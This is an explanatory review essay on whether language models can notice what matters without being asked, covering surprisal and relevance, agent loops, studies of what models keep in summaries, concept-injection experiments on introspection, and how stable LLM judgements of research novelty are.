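# Autonomous Salience Detection in Language Models Trained to Follow Prompts

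## The question, its origin and its terms

Autonomous salience detection is the ability to pick out what deserves attention without being told what to look for, or even asked to look. Something is salient if it deserves attention now, given some goal or standing interest. A smell of gas is salient to anyone who wants to stay alive, and a wrong date is salient to a proofreader. People pick out such things all day, mostly without effort. It is less clear whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do the same. Their developers train them to answer what a user has asked. If a user asked for the spelling in a contract to be corrected, a model that did only that would ignore a clause that could ruin the client.

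Developers reward language models for prompt compliance, which means doing what the prompt asks in the way that raters or users like. A sceptic infers from this training that such a model has no sense of what matters beyond the request, and that it will stay silent about everything else, however much it knows.

### How a language model runs

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software generates text by drawing one token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again. The model's weights store what it learned. They are a very large set of numbers that developers adjust during training and normally leave fixed afterwards.

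The prompt is the text that a person or program gives the model. It may contain a question, a whole book, or rules that a service's operator puts before every conversation. The prompt has to fit into the context window, which is the text that the model can draw on while it writes an answer. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows*, the answer takes up room in the window too. The page compares the window to a working memory, separate from the training data. The model can't use a fact that is in neither the window nor its weights unless it can fetch the fact with a tool.

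A base model is the product of the first stage of training, in which it learns only to predict text. Asked for the capital of France, it may name Paris, or it may continue with more quiz questions, because a list of quiz questions is also a likely continuation. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through instruction tuning, which trains it further to answer requests, usually with preference ratings from people or from another model. Instruction tuning is part of post-training, the refinement that follows the initial training. Developers increasingly look to post-training for gains in capability, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, which cites that year's international expert report.

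A deployed model computes only when something calls it, so no thought can occur to it between calls. Anthropic's developer documentation describes an interface that takes a list of messages and generates the next one. It calls longer conversations "stateless", meaning that the application must resend the earlier messages with each new one. Products that seem to remember their users work around this with written notes. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* describes an arrangement in which Claude writes a note in one conversation and the software inserts it at the start of the next.

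The same page describes what happens when a conversation is about to exceed the window. The application holds back the user's latest message and asks Claude to summarize the conversation so far. The summary then replaces the history, and the application sends the held-back message. Claude has to decide what was important in perhaps hours of work, which is a real judgement of salience, but the application decides when Claude makes it.

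In an agent loop, most calls to the model involve no human. A program sends the model a task, and the model replies with an action, such as a web search or a command to run. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, until the model declares the work finished or the budget runs out. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, from August 2026, describes a large example in which a staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a then unsolved problem about prime numbers. The model spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which were other instances of Claude with their own jobs, and together they ran 2,400 commands. Most of the text that steered the later calls must have come from earlier calls and the tools, and very little from the staff member.

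The claim that a model "computes only when called" is therefore true, but it settles less than it appears to, because a timer can call a model every minute of the day. The harder question is what the model would attend to when nobody has put a question in its context.

### Where the question arose

*LLM Daydreaming*, a 2025 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, has as its epigraph Picasso's complaint about calculating machines: "They can only give you answers." The essay takes up a puzzle from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wondered why no chatbot seemed to have produced a major breakthrough or an unexpected insight. The models held a vast store of knowledge and scored well on benchmarks, and tens of millions of people had made serious use of them since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. With the right hints, the models came very close to such insights.

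One of Gwern's two explanations was that the weights are frozen, so a model cannot learn from what it has just thought or seen. Gwern compared this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories, and knew of no one with that condition who had produced a major novelty. The comparison is suggestive but weak, since few people have the condition and most people without it produce no major novelties either. The weights also don't have to be frozen. As Gwern noted, a long-standing technique called dynamic evaluation updates a model's weights while it runs.

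The explanation that gave the essay its title concerns daydreaming, which neuroscientists associate strongly with the brain's default mode network, a set of regions that become active when a person is not concentrating on anything. Thoughts then arise involuntarily and without warning. Gwern's examples include a pun ("you can buy kohl at Kohl's", kohl being eye make-up and Kohl's an American department store), a sudden worry about whether the stove is off, and the realisation, decades late, that a girl at a college party had been flirting. The idea for the essay came in the same way, while Gwern was writing about the aesthetics of video games. Language models, by contrast, are "called with a specific prompt to do a task, and they do it". As a remedy, Gwern proposed a background process in which one model looks for links between randomly paired facts and another judges the results.

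The essay's evidence about brains is mostly introspection, and Gwern was open about that, answering "I don't know" to the question of where such thinking happens. The contrast with models fairly described how people used them at the time, but it combines two differences. People think when nobody has asked them anything, and they also have some way of letting the pun through while holding back many duller pairings. A timer can give a model the first ability. The second requires a way to select which thoughts get through, and the quality of those thoughts depends heavily on the selection method.

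In an online discussion of the essay, one reader replied that human minds probably select by salience rather than novelty, and that salience might be easier to build. The reader gave no argument, but Gwern's own examples support the remark. Someone may have worried about the stove a hundred times before, but the worry still interrupts them because a fire would matter.

The premise that models had made no breakthrough is now out of date. The clearest counterexample comes from *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), which reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. That moves the question from whether models can produce insights to who picks the problem and who recognises the result. Another reader of Gwern's essay had already made a similar distinction, crediting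 the discovery to the scientist who has an idea and gets a model to sift the data for it, however much of the work the model does, but to the model if it is idle, decides to fetch some data and comes back with a finding.

Real cases fall between those two. After the August session, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) that Claude could do interesting research, not just solve "specific problems that are fed into it". But Jarred Sumner, who is not a mathematician, had chosen the problem, the Riemann hypothesis, and left the mathematical decisions to Claude. Claude did not solve it in that session, but produced a result on a related question nobody had asked it. Its subagents downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had already published the result. Claude then offered to write up the finding and recommended that a human number theorist examine it.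 Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* reports less flatteringly that the model quickly gave up on the conjecture and moved to a similar-sounding question.

Both accounts fit the events, since moving to a neighbouring problem can mean either seeing a better target or settling for an easier one. Before that, according to Anthropic, Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and went further only after Sumner told it to try again. His later messages were mostly variants of "keep going". He contributed no mathematics, but he judged that the problem was still worth a day and a half of computing, which is also a judgement of salience. Because a company selected this case for publication, it cannot show how often such sessions end with a finding that the model rightly thinks important.

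### Surprisal, novelty, interestingness and relevance

Arguments about whether models notice important things tend to slide between four properties. They come apart in simple cases.

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what occurred. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit:

surprisal(x) = −log₂ p(x)

A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit. The surprisal of a text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. In a string of 20 letters drawn at random from the alphabet, each letter has a probability of 1/26 and carries log₂ 26 ≈ 4.70 bits, so the string carries about 94 bits. A language model that assigned the letters unequal probabilities would give such strings a higher surprisal on average. An English sentence of the same length has far lower surprisal, even though the random string contains nothing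 to think about.

The opposite failure is more serious in practice. Suppose a payments log contains the line "Paid invoice 48213907, 1,250.00" twice in a row. On first appearance, the invoice number alone can carry up to 8 × log₂ 10 ≈ 26.6 bits, since nothing earlier in the text predicts its eight digits. On second appearance, a model can copy them from the line above, and the surprisal of the whole line may drop close to zero. But the second line matters more, because it shows that the company has paid twice. Sorting the log by surprisal would rank this duplicate payment below the original.

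An accountant would still be startled by the second line, because accountants expect one payment per invoice. A language model's surprisal measures only how unlikely the text is. The model may well have learned the accountant's expectation too, but its token probabilities are the wrong way to check.

Novelty is difference from a stated body of earlier material, such as a training corpus, a scientific literature or one user's knowledge. The body must be stated because what counts as new depends on it. A proof can be new to a student even if it was published a century ago, which is why the August session included a search of the literature. Novelty is also very easy to produce. Adding two random 40-digit numbers gives a true equation that nobody needs and that almost certainly nobody has written down, since there are about 10⁸⁰ such pairs.

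Interestingness is the judgement that something is worth further thought. The pun about kohl is a small example. It is new to the person who thinks of it and has no use, but Gwern still counts it as interesting because the connection is unexpected. Something can also be interesting without being new to everyone. Gwern mentions the CIA faking vampire attacks, which historians already know about but which delights most people when they first hear of it.

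Goal-directed relevance is how much an item would change what someone pursuing a given goal should do or believe. When the goal is measured in money, an item's relevance is the value of the best action available to someone who knows the item, minus the value of what that person would have done without knowing it. If the company can recall the duplicate payment at a cost of 20, noticing the line is worth 1,230. The vampire story is worth nothing to someone filling in a tax return, and Gwern expected users to find such interruptions annoying.

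| Item | Surprisal as text | Novelty | Interestingness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty random letters | About 94 bits | New to almost any corpus | None | None |
| Second copy of a payment line | Close to zero | None | Slight, except to an auditor | High for whoever pays |
| The kohl pun | Moderate | New to the person who thinks of it | Some | None |
| Sum of two random 40-digit numbers | Very high | New to almost any corpus | None | None |
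| The vampire story, during a tax return | Moderate | Old | High for many people | None |

Researchers can compute surprisal exactly and estimate novelty from a corpus. Interestingness and relevance are harder to measure because they depend on an observer and a goal. Bayesian surprise, which measures how far evidence shifts an observer's beliefs, is a partial solution. It assigns the random string a value near zero if the observer already knew that the letters were random. Reporting the easier measures as salience can be badly misleading, as the payments log shows.

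### Three grades of autonomy

"Autonomous" also has several meanings. In the least demanding one, the model judges what matters, but a person or a program decides when it does so. For example, a person may give the model ten items and ask which matters most, or, as with the overfull conversation, a program may prompt it for a summary.

The next case is watching under a standing instruction, as when an operator tells a model to read the payments log all night and report problems. The model must now decide when to speak as well as what to speak about, and it can err by staying silent. Such instructions vary widely in how much they leave to the model's judgement. "Flag any payment above 10,000" leaves nothing to judgement, and an ordinary program would do the job better. "Tell me anything I would want to know" doesn't specify what to look for, so the model has nearly as much to decide as it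 would with no instruction.

In the most demanding grade, the model selects without being told to look for anything. Its context contains either provided material or only its own earlier output. Gwern found this ability lacking in models.

Autonomous salience detection, taken strictly, may be impossible for any system. Salience is by definition relative to a goal or an interest, so a system with neither could choose only at random or by some fixed measure such as surprisal. Human attention seems free of goals because its goals are old and unspoken. Evolution gave people an interest in danger and mates, among much else, and upbringing and work added more. Kavya, in *Kavya's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, remarked that the ideas that plague the human subconscious are tied to our "persistent, internal questions". If so, an idea that seems to come from nowhere often answers an earlier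 question that the person never let go of.

The grade remains usable on a weaker reading, in which the model's context contains no stated interest and the interest that guides selection came from training. This puts a model in roughly a person's position, with developers and training text in place of evolution and parents. The parallel is loose because a person's preoccupations change with experience, while a model's weights normally stay fixed, so a new preoccupation can carry over from one conversation to the next only through saved notes.

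On this reading, almost anything could pass the test. A model with an empty prompt will write about something, and one could always say that it selected its topic. Similarly, a model that developers trained to warn about dangerous mixtures of medicines might give such a warning to a user who asked only about dosage. No instruction in the context called for the warning, but the developers had in effect given one during training. Two conditions make the test harder to pass by accident. The model's choices should beat chance by a standard set beforehand, such as the later verdict of experts or the money that an early warning saved. The model should also make such choices in kinds of cases that its training did not specifically cover. People meet both conditions, though unevenly, and it would be unfair to require perfection of machines.

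### The sceptical argument

The case against models runs as follows.

1. Models have no usable ranking of importance.
2. They cannot judge the novelty or interest of their own output.
3. Compliance training ties relevance to the prompt.
4. So models miss what nobody asked about.
5. Loops that remove the human do not repair this.

The conclusion is that current language models cannot detect salience autonomously. Each premise is an empirical claim that could be true of a model from 2023 and false of one from 2026, as happened with Gwern's premise about breakthroughs.

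The argument also mixes a model's ability to rank information with its disposition to volunteer it. If a model ranks information very well on request but volunteers nothing, the claim that it has no usable ranking is false, and one extra sentence in the prompt might be enough to make it volunteer what it ranks highly. If the model cannot rank at all, no wording will help. Someone who sees only that the model volunteers nothing cannot tell which of these is the case.

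The simplest test of the ranking is to give a model material whose important parts are already known, from human judgements or from later events, and check whether it picks out the same parts. The agreement should hold when the request is reworded, since a ranking that reverses with the phrasing hardly counts as one. Researchers can also look inside the model for a quantity that tracks importance. Finding one would not be enough, because a model may carry information that it never uses. If altering the quantity changed what the model kept or dropped, researchers would be justified in calling it "usable".

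Judging its own output is harder for a model, because the blind spot that produced a weak idea may also hide the weakness. The premise would be false if a model's scores for its own ideas predicted the scores of experts who did not know where the ideas came from, or predicted which ideas later held up. The scores would also have to be about as accurate for its own work as for other people's, since favouritism could otherwise explain them. The August session is some evidence against the premise, because Claude did pick out a result as worth writing up. However, it established novelty by searching the literature, which is sensible but different from recognising novelty on sight, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians then studied and validated the work.

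The claim about compliance training is causal, so testing it requires a comparison. Researchers can give the same material to a base model and the instruction-tuned model made from it, and see which more often brings up something important that lies outside the request. If the tuned model did so as often or more often, that would count against the premise. This comparison is hard to set up because a base model continues text and doesn't reliably treat a prompt as a request, so what looks like an unprompted observation may be only what such a document would usually contain next. Evidence about the ratings would also help. If raters prefer answers that mention a problem the user didn't ask about, training for compliance may teach models to look beyond the prompt.

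An experimenter can test whether models miss problems they weren't asked about by planting a serious problem in material that the model is handling for another purpose, and counting how often the model mentions it. The experiment also needs clean material, because a model that raised an alarm about everything would catch every planted problem. False alarms can outnumber true ones when important things are rare. If one log line in 1,000 matters, and a model flags 99% of the lines that matter and 1% of the rest, then in 1,000 lines it raises about one true alarm and ten false ones. About 91% of its warnings are wrong, and most people would soon stop reading them. A developer who trains a model to keep quiet may be doing so for this reason. Some silence is therefore a reasonable policy, and an experimenter who counts only the misses will mistake it for a failure to notice problems.

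The claim about loops covers two kinds of set-up. In a task-free loop, software feeds a model's output back as its next input without giving it a task. The other kind contains a critic, which scores candidate outputs and selects which to keep. Either kind would count against the sceptic if it kept producing material that outsiders judged worthwhile, at a higher rate than ordinary prompting does with the same amount of computing. The rate matters because a long enough run will produce something good by luck, and a person who then picks it out has done the salience detection. People can also influence a loop in less visible ways, by writing the text that starts it, wording the critic's criteria, or deciding when to stop the run and which transcript to publish.

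## Whether models have an internal ranking of importance

The sceptic's first premise is that language models have no usable ranking of importance. The components called attention heads are weak evidence against it, because they resemble human attention mostly in name. Better evidence comes from what models keep when space is limited, and from experiments that alter a model's internal state to test whether it detects the change.

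### Attention weights

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. For each token the model holds a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and each layer reads that list and adds to it. An attention head is the part of a layer that moves information from one token to another. It computes a query, a key and a value from each hidden state, compares the query at position T with the key at every position up to T, and turns the matches into weights:

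a(T, j) = exp(q_T · k_j / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q_T · k_i / √d)

Here d is the length of the query. The head then mixes the values in those proportions and adds the result to the hidden state at T.

An attention head's weights sum to 1, so the head distributes all of its attention even when the text contains nothing important. A head that links pronouns to nouns will put a large weight on the right noun, however minor that noun is. Even a small model has about a thousand heads, each with its own weights. A large weight also has almost no effect when the value vector it multiplies is close to zero.

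Attention weights can also be high on the wrong token. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three small models a prompt with ten labelled tokens. In some runs they added a vector representing a concept to the hidden state at one of the ten. The model had to name the altered position or answer "none". Guessing among the positions would succeed 10% of the time, and the models averaged between 44% and 66%. One or two attention heads in a single layer contributed most to selecting the position. When the researchers redirected those heads towards another candidate, that candidate became the most frequent answer, so attention can change what a model reports. But the heads were attending to the token just after the altered one, so using their weights to measure importance would have identified the wrong token.

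Whatever makes attention heads attend to a token may be closer to salience than the attention itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) told Anthropic's Claude models to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing out a sentence. The models represented the word more strongly than when he told them not to think about it, and promising a reward worked about as well as giving an instruction. Lindsey speculated that a circuit might compute how "attention-worthy" a piece of text is and tag it for other heads to read. Such a tag would be a ranking of sorts, but in his experiment he had already indicated in the prompt which word was important.

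### What models keep when space runs out

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) infers the ranking from what models include in summaries of different lengths. A model limited to ten words has to drop nearly everything, so it presumably keeps what it ranks highest. The researchers had 13 models from the OLMo, Mistral, Llama and GPT-4o families summarise documents in up to 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. The prompt gave the length but did not say what to include. The documents were 200 abstracts of clinical trials, 185 related-work sections from papers on language processing, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts.

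To compare content across documents, the researchers used questions. GPT-4o read sample summaries and proposed questions that most documents of a genre would answer, such as which treatments a trial compared. After merging paraphrases, the researchers had between 10 and 21 questions per genre. Another model answered each question from the full document and split the answer into single claims, and a third checked which of those claims a summary supported. The score of a summary s on a question t is the supported share:

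f(t, s) = (claims in the full answer that s supports) / (all claims in the full answer)

If a question keeps a high score as the summaries shrink, the model is protecting its answer.

One of the trials was a multicentre, randomised, double-blind, phase 3 comparison of the diabetes drug DBPR108 with an established drug, sitagliptin, and with a placebo. It assigned 462 of its 766 adults with type 2 diabetes to DBPR108 and 152 to each of the other groups. Suppose a model's summary at the shortest limit was "Trial tests DBPR108 against sitagliptin in type 2 diabetes," and its 20-word summary was "Trial of 766 adults with type 2 diabetes compared a daily 100 mg dose of DBPR108 with sitagliptin and placebo." These summaries are invented, but the facts and questions are real, and the scoring would go as follows.

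| Question | Claims in the full answer | Score at 10 words | Score at 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which treatments did the trial compare? | DBPR108, its dose, sitagliptin, its dose, placebo | 2/5 = 0.40 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| How did the trial select and divide participants? | Adults, type 2 diabetes, random assignment, 766 in all, three group sizes | 1/7 ≈ 0.14 | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 |
| What was the study design? | Multicentre, randomised, double-blind, phase 3 | 0/4 = 0 | 0/4 = 0 |

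By these scores, the model ranks the treatments above the participants and the participants above the design. Averaging the scores over all the documents in a genre gives the ranking for that genre.

The real summaries of trials showed a clear order of importance. The focus of the study and the condition treated scored well even at ten words, while the design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly at 100 words or more. Only 26% of the abstracts reported adverse effects, but in summaries of those abstracts the effects had a consistent place in that order, so the models were not simply following how often a topic came up.

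The order was also much the same from model to model. When the researchers compared which claims each summary included, repeated runs of one model agreed at about 0.80 for trials and 0.75 for the other genres, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models from the same family did not consistently agree with each other more than with outsiders, so the ranking is unlikely to come from a single company's training choices. It more likely comes from the text that all these models learned from, which includes many examples of people summarising.

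The models could not reliably report this ranking. When they were asked to rate each question's importance from 1 to 5, the order of their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.33 with the order in their summaries, where 1 would mean identical orders. It was 0.12 for the weakest model, OLMo, and 0.56 for GPT-4o mini. The ratings also changed from run to run, with an average correlation of 0.45 between runs, compared with 0.98 for the order recovered from summaries.

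The score of 0.98 overstates the models' consistency, because a baseline that filled its summaries at random scored 0.92. Averaging over a whole corpus makes almost any procedure look consistent, so the agreement on individual claims is better evidence of a ranking. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap between the models' ratings and their behaviour. On the question about significant statistical results, their ratings averaged 4.0, while their summaries scored the equivalent of 2.5. But a summary that included the one decisive figure and left out five minor ones would score badly even if the model had ranked that figure first.

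Eighteen experts rated the same questions under nearly the same instructions. The published conclusion is that the models' rankings match human ones only weakly. The average correlation between summaries and human ratings was 0.24, compared with 0.22 for random summaries, but correlations differed greatly between genres.

| Genre | Experts with one another | Random summaries with experts | Llama 3.1 70B's summaries with experts | GPT-4o's ratings with experts |
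|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting transcripts | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Clinical trials | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Related-work sections | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Astrophysics discussions | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.44 |

The Llama model's summaries of meetings matched people's judgments of importance about as well as people matched one another. Its summaries of clinical trials did worse than random text. All three physicians gave the statistical results the top mark, but the models' summaries gave more space to implications and recommendations. One physician thought readers should work those out for themselves. The astrophysicists barely agreed among themselves, so no ranking could have matched them all.

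Surprisingly, GPT-4o's ratings were closer to the experts' ratings in every genre than the experts' were to one another, although its own summaries followed a noticeably different order. It may have learned how to summarise separately from what people say about good summaries. The same could be true of the experts, who rated questions but did not write any summaries.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, give a reason to distrust what models say about their own work. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its process. Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. They count a self-report as introspective only if the internal state it describes helped to cause the report, and they thought Gemini was more likely imitating human writers. GPT-4o's reasons for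 its ratings may be imitation too. But they accept an indirect kind of introspection, in which a model infers a setting that controls its randomness from the style of its own text. A model could similarly learn its ranking of importance by writing a ten-word summary and looking at what it kept.

GPT-4o derived the summarisation experiment's questions from the models' summaries, so the experiment could not count a fact as lost if every model always omitted it. Such facts matter most to a sceptic. The models were also responding to a request to summarise, which required them to select information. They chose the criteria themselves, but that is only the least demanding grade of autonomy. The researchers also used only one plain prompt, so it is unclear how much the ranking depends on its wording.

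### Whether a model can notice a change inside itself

If a ranking guides a model's summaries but not its ratings, the process that produces the ratings may not have access to the ranking. Researchers have therefore asked whether models can report anything about their own processing. Lindsey tests this with concept injection, which means putting a known state into the model and checking whether the model reports it.

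He first recorded Claude's hidden state just before it answered a request to talk about a word such as "bread". He then subtracted the average state for 100 other words, which left a vector v that roughly represents bread. In a new conversation, he told Claude that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so in half of the trials, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. While Claude processed the question and answered it, software added the vector to the hidden state h at one layer, multiplied by a strength α:

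h′ = h + α·v

The text did not contain the word "bread". A trial counted as a success only if Claude reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept and then named it correctly. This rule excluded cases in which Claude wrote about bread and then inferred from its own writing that bread was the injected concept.

Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would matter if real anomalies were rare. Injections did not make Claude say yes more often to unrelated questions, such as whether Australia is larger than Asia, so it had not simply become more agreeable.

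The result depended heavily on telling Claude what might happen. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the open models Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B gave more false alarms and detected fewer injections when the question came without an explanation, though even that question prompts a model to look for something unusual.

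Another of Lindsey's experiments required less prompting. He inserted an unlikely word, such as "bread", as Claude's answer and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually said it had not. If he had injected the concept of bread earlier in the conversation, Claude more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for having said it. So Claude was checking the word at least partly against its earlier internal state, although nobody had mentioned injections, but it did so only because it was asked about the word.

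Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma detects injected concepts. Many weak signals respond to a disturbance, and together they suppress a smaller set of features that otherwise push the answer towards "no". Switching off whole attention layers barely affected detection. The largest effect came from a multilayer perceptron, a component that processes each position separately. Replacing its output with its normal value cut detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. But Zou and colleagues, using a different task, found 32 attention heads that together influenced whether a model reported a change, so the role of attention remains unsettled.

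Gemma often answered "no" by default even when there was an internal signal of the injection. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's hidden state associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The base version of Gemma could not detect injections, since it reported one about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one.

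### The dispute over introspection

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models for introspection without altering them. They gave each model pairs of sentences that differed in one grammatical feature and computed log P(S₁) − log P(S₂) to see which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. They also asked the model which sentence was better English. If its answers drew on its own knowledge, they should track its own probabilities more closely than those of a very similar model, such as the same model trained from a different random start. They found no such advantage, either on this question or when they asked which next word was more likely. Most models did well on grammar by both methods but often got different items right with each.

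The same split appeared between summaries and ratings, but in this domain researchers can measure the underlying knowledge exactly. The test is weak when twins have nearly identical knowledge, because a model that reads its own state perfectly will also predict its twin almost perfectly, and its advantage in predicting itself will be hard to see. Concept injection avoids this problem because the change exists only in the run that the experimenter altered.

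What the model detects in such a run is less clear. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%, with no false alarms in 30 and 50 control trials respectively. They named the right concept far less often, at most 13.9% and 12.9% of the time. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" in 74.8% of cases. Correct names tended to come later in the answer than wrong ones, as though the injection had gradually steered the text towards the concept after the model had reported an injection.

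Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is odd without identifying what it is. Their controls also show that the effect is fragile. At many layers, the models were as likely to report an injection in another model as in themselves. Even at a layer where the effect held up, Qwen said in 29% of trials at one injection strength that it felt as though it had hands.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether models can tell an altered hidden state from an odd prompt. They added trials in which the text told the model it was obsessed with some concept, but they left its hidden state alone. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported injected thoughts in these trials. The models did no better when "manipulated text" was offered as a separate answer. Singh and colleagues attribute this to a general sensitivity to irregularity, which doesn't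 require a model to represent its own states.

That objection is serious for claims about introspection, but less so for claims about salience. A system meant to detect problems should react to oddities in the text as well as in itself, so a general anomaly detector would be a useful start. Its main weakness is that it would detect oddity rather than importance, and could easily miss the duplicate line in the payments log.

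*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about how a model becomes able to report a ranking. The researchers trained Qwen3 32B to choose between products on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. Each character had five hidden weights, which set how much features such as price and noise mattered to that character. The model saw only the choices, so it had to learn a small ranking of importance for each character. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it to state the weights it was using.

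After 1,000 training steps, a ranking controlled the model's choices well, but the model's reports barely reflected it. The weights implied by its choices correlated with the true ones at 0.82, but its stated weights correlated with those implied weights at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

Atkinson and colleagues then estimated, in 32 matched pairs of models, how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The overlap between the two tasks averaged 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in those that did not. In the accurate models, both tasks relied most on layer 38. In the others, reporting still relied most on layer 38 but choosing relied most on layer 49, which suggests that the preferences arose too late in the network for the reporting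 process to use. The method distinguishes groups of models better than individual ones, and five numerical weights are far simpler than a sense of what matters in a medical abstract. Still, the study shows how a ranking can guide behaviour without being available for report, and how further training can change that.

As worded, the sceptic's first premise is false for the models in these experiments. They rank the contents of a document fairly consistently, and the ranking determines what they write. The experiments don't rule out a narrower premise, that a high rank doesn't make a model interrupt its work to check a figure, question the task or tell the user something else. Deciding which words to keep requires only that the ranking influence the next token. A model that includes a drug's side effects in a ten-word summary has ranked them highly, but it may still finish the summary without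 considering whether anyone should be taking the drug.

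## Whether models can judge novelty and interest, including in their own work

The sceptic's second premise is that models cannot judge the novelty or interest of their own output. A model can shorten a report on a clinical trial using only the report, but to decide whether an idea is new, it has to know what other people have already written, and almost none of that is in the prompt. Most of the evidence concerns models' judgements of other people's work, which should be easier.

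### Why novelty is hard to judge from inside

An idea x is novel, relative to a body of earlier work C, if nothing in C comes too close to it:

x is novel if d(x, c) > τ for every c in C

Here d is the difference between two ideas, and τ is the smallest difference that counts. The judge has to recall the nearest earlier work and needs a sensible value for τ.

A judge can refute a claim of novelty by finding one sufficiently similar paper, but to confirm the claim it must rule out every paper in C. A judge that forgets papers will therefore tend to call old ideas new. Suppose 10 ideas in 100 are new, and a judge accepts all 10 but recalls the decisive earlier paper for only 80% of the 90 old ones. It will call 28 ideas novel, and 18 of them (about 64%) will be old.

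If a model mistakes an old idea for its own new one because it doesn't recall the source, it will probably make the same mistake when it judges the idea's novelty. A literature search, like Claude's in the August session, can find sources that the model doesn't recall.

Even with perfect recall, someone would still have to choose τ. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for new research ideas. One of its ideas was "Causal Multimodal Transformers", a design for learning how events in one medium, such as sound, influence later events in another, such as video. A computer science professor who did not know that a model had written the proposal called it a "generic shallow combination" and pointed to a paper with more than 3,000 citations. Someone could know that paper well and still think the combination was new.

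### How far verdicts move with the wording

Developers of systems that generate research ideas often use a language model to score the ideas or choose among them. To test such judges on ideas whose novelty was fairly certain, Sternlicht and colleagues took 154 papers accepted for 2026 by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Each paper's ratings were in the top tenth of its research area, and most of its reviewers had praised its originality while none had disputed it. The researchers paired each paper's idea with one from a rejected paper in the same area whose reviewers had criticised its originality. In another set of pairs, the less novel idea came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received only the name of the research area.

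The researchers assumed that the machine-written ideas were less novel than the human ones. The professor compared 30 pairs, each with one human and one machine-written idea, without knowing where the ideas came from, and preferred the human idea every time. The assumption therefore held even for the 25 pairs that the best judge had got wrong, where it was most likely to fail, but only one person checked it.

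Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI judged which idea in each pair was more novel. Each model judged every pair six times, three times in each order, and its final answer was the idea it chose more often. A tie counted as half right. When the prompt contained detailed criteria for novelty, the models scored between 80% and 87% on the human-written pairs, where guessing would score 50%. They can't have memorised the reviewers' opinions, because the conference released the reviews after the models' training data ended. The models can evidently tell original papers from unoriginal ones, at least when the papers come from opposite extremes.

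Their verdicts were much less stable when one of the ideas was machine-written. The table shows the percentage correct on those pairs for four versions of the question, again with ties counted as half right.

| Judge | Detailed criteria | "Reviewers judged one novel" | "Which is novel?" | "Reviewers judged one more novel" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.1 | 66.2 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.1 | 95.5 | 77.0 | 71.8 |
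| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0 | 100.0 | 86.0 | 86.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 66.6 | 82.5 | 60.1 | 54.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.3 | 84.4 | 78.2 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5 | 94.8 | 45.8 | 62.7 |

GPT-5.4 scored 94.8% when the prompt stated that conference reviewers had judged one idea novel and the other not. Without that statement, it did worse than guessing and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. Two different verdicts on the same pair cannot both be right, so this instability would be a problem even if the assumption about machine-written ideas were false. The same change lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by only 14 points and GPT-5.2's by only 6, so a prompt that is reliable for one judge may not work for another.

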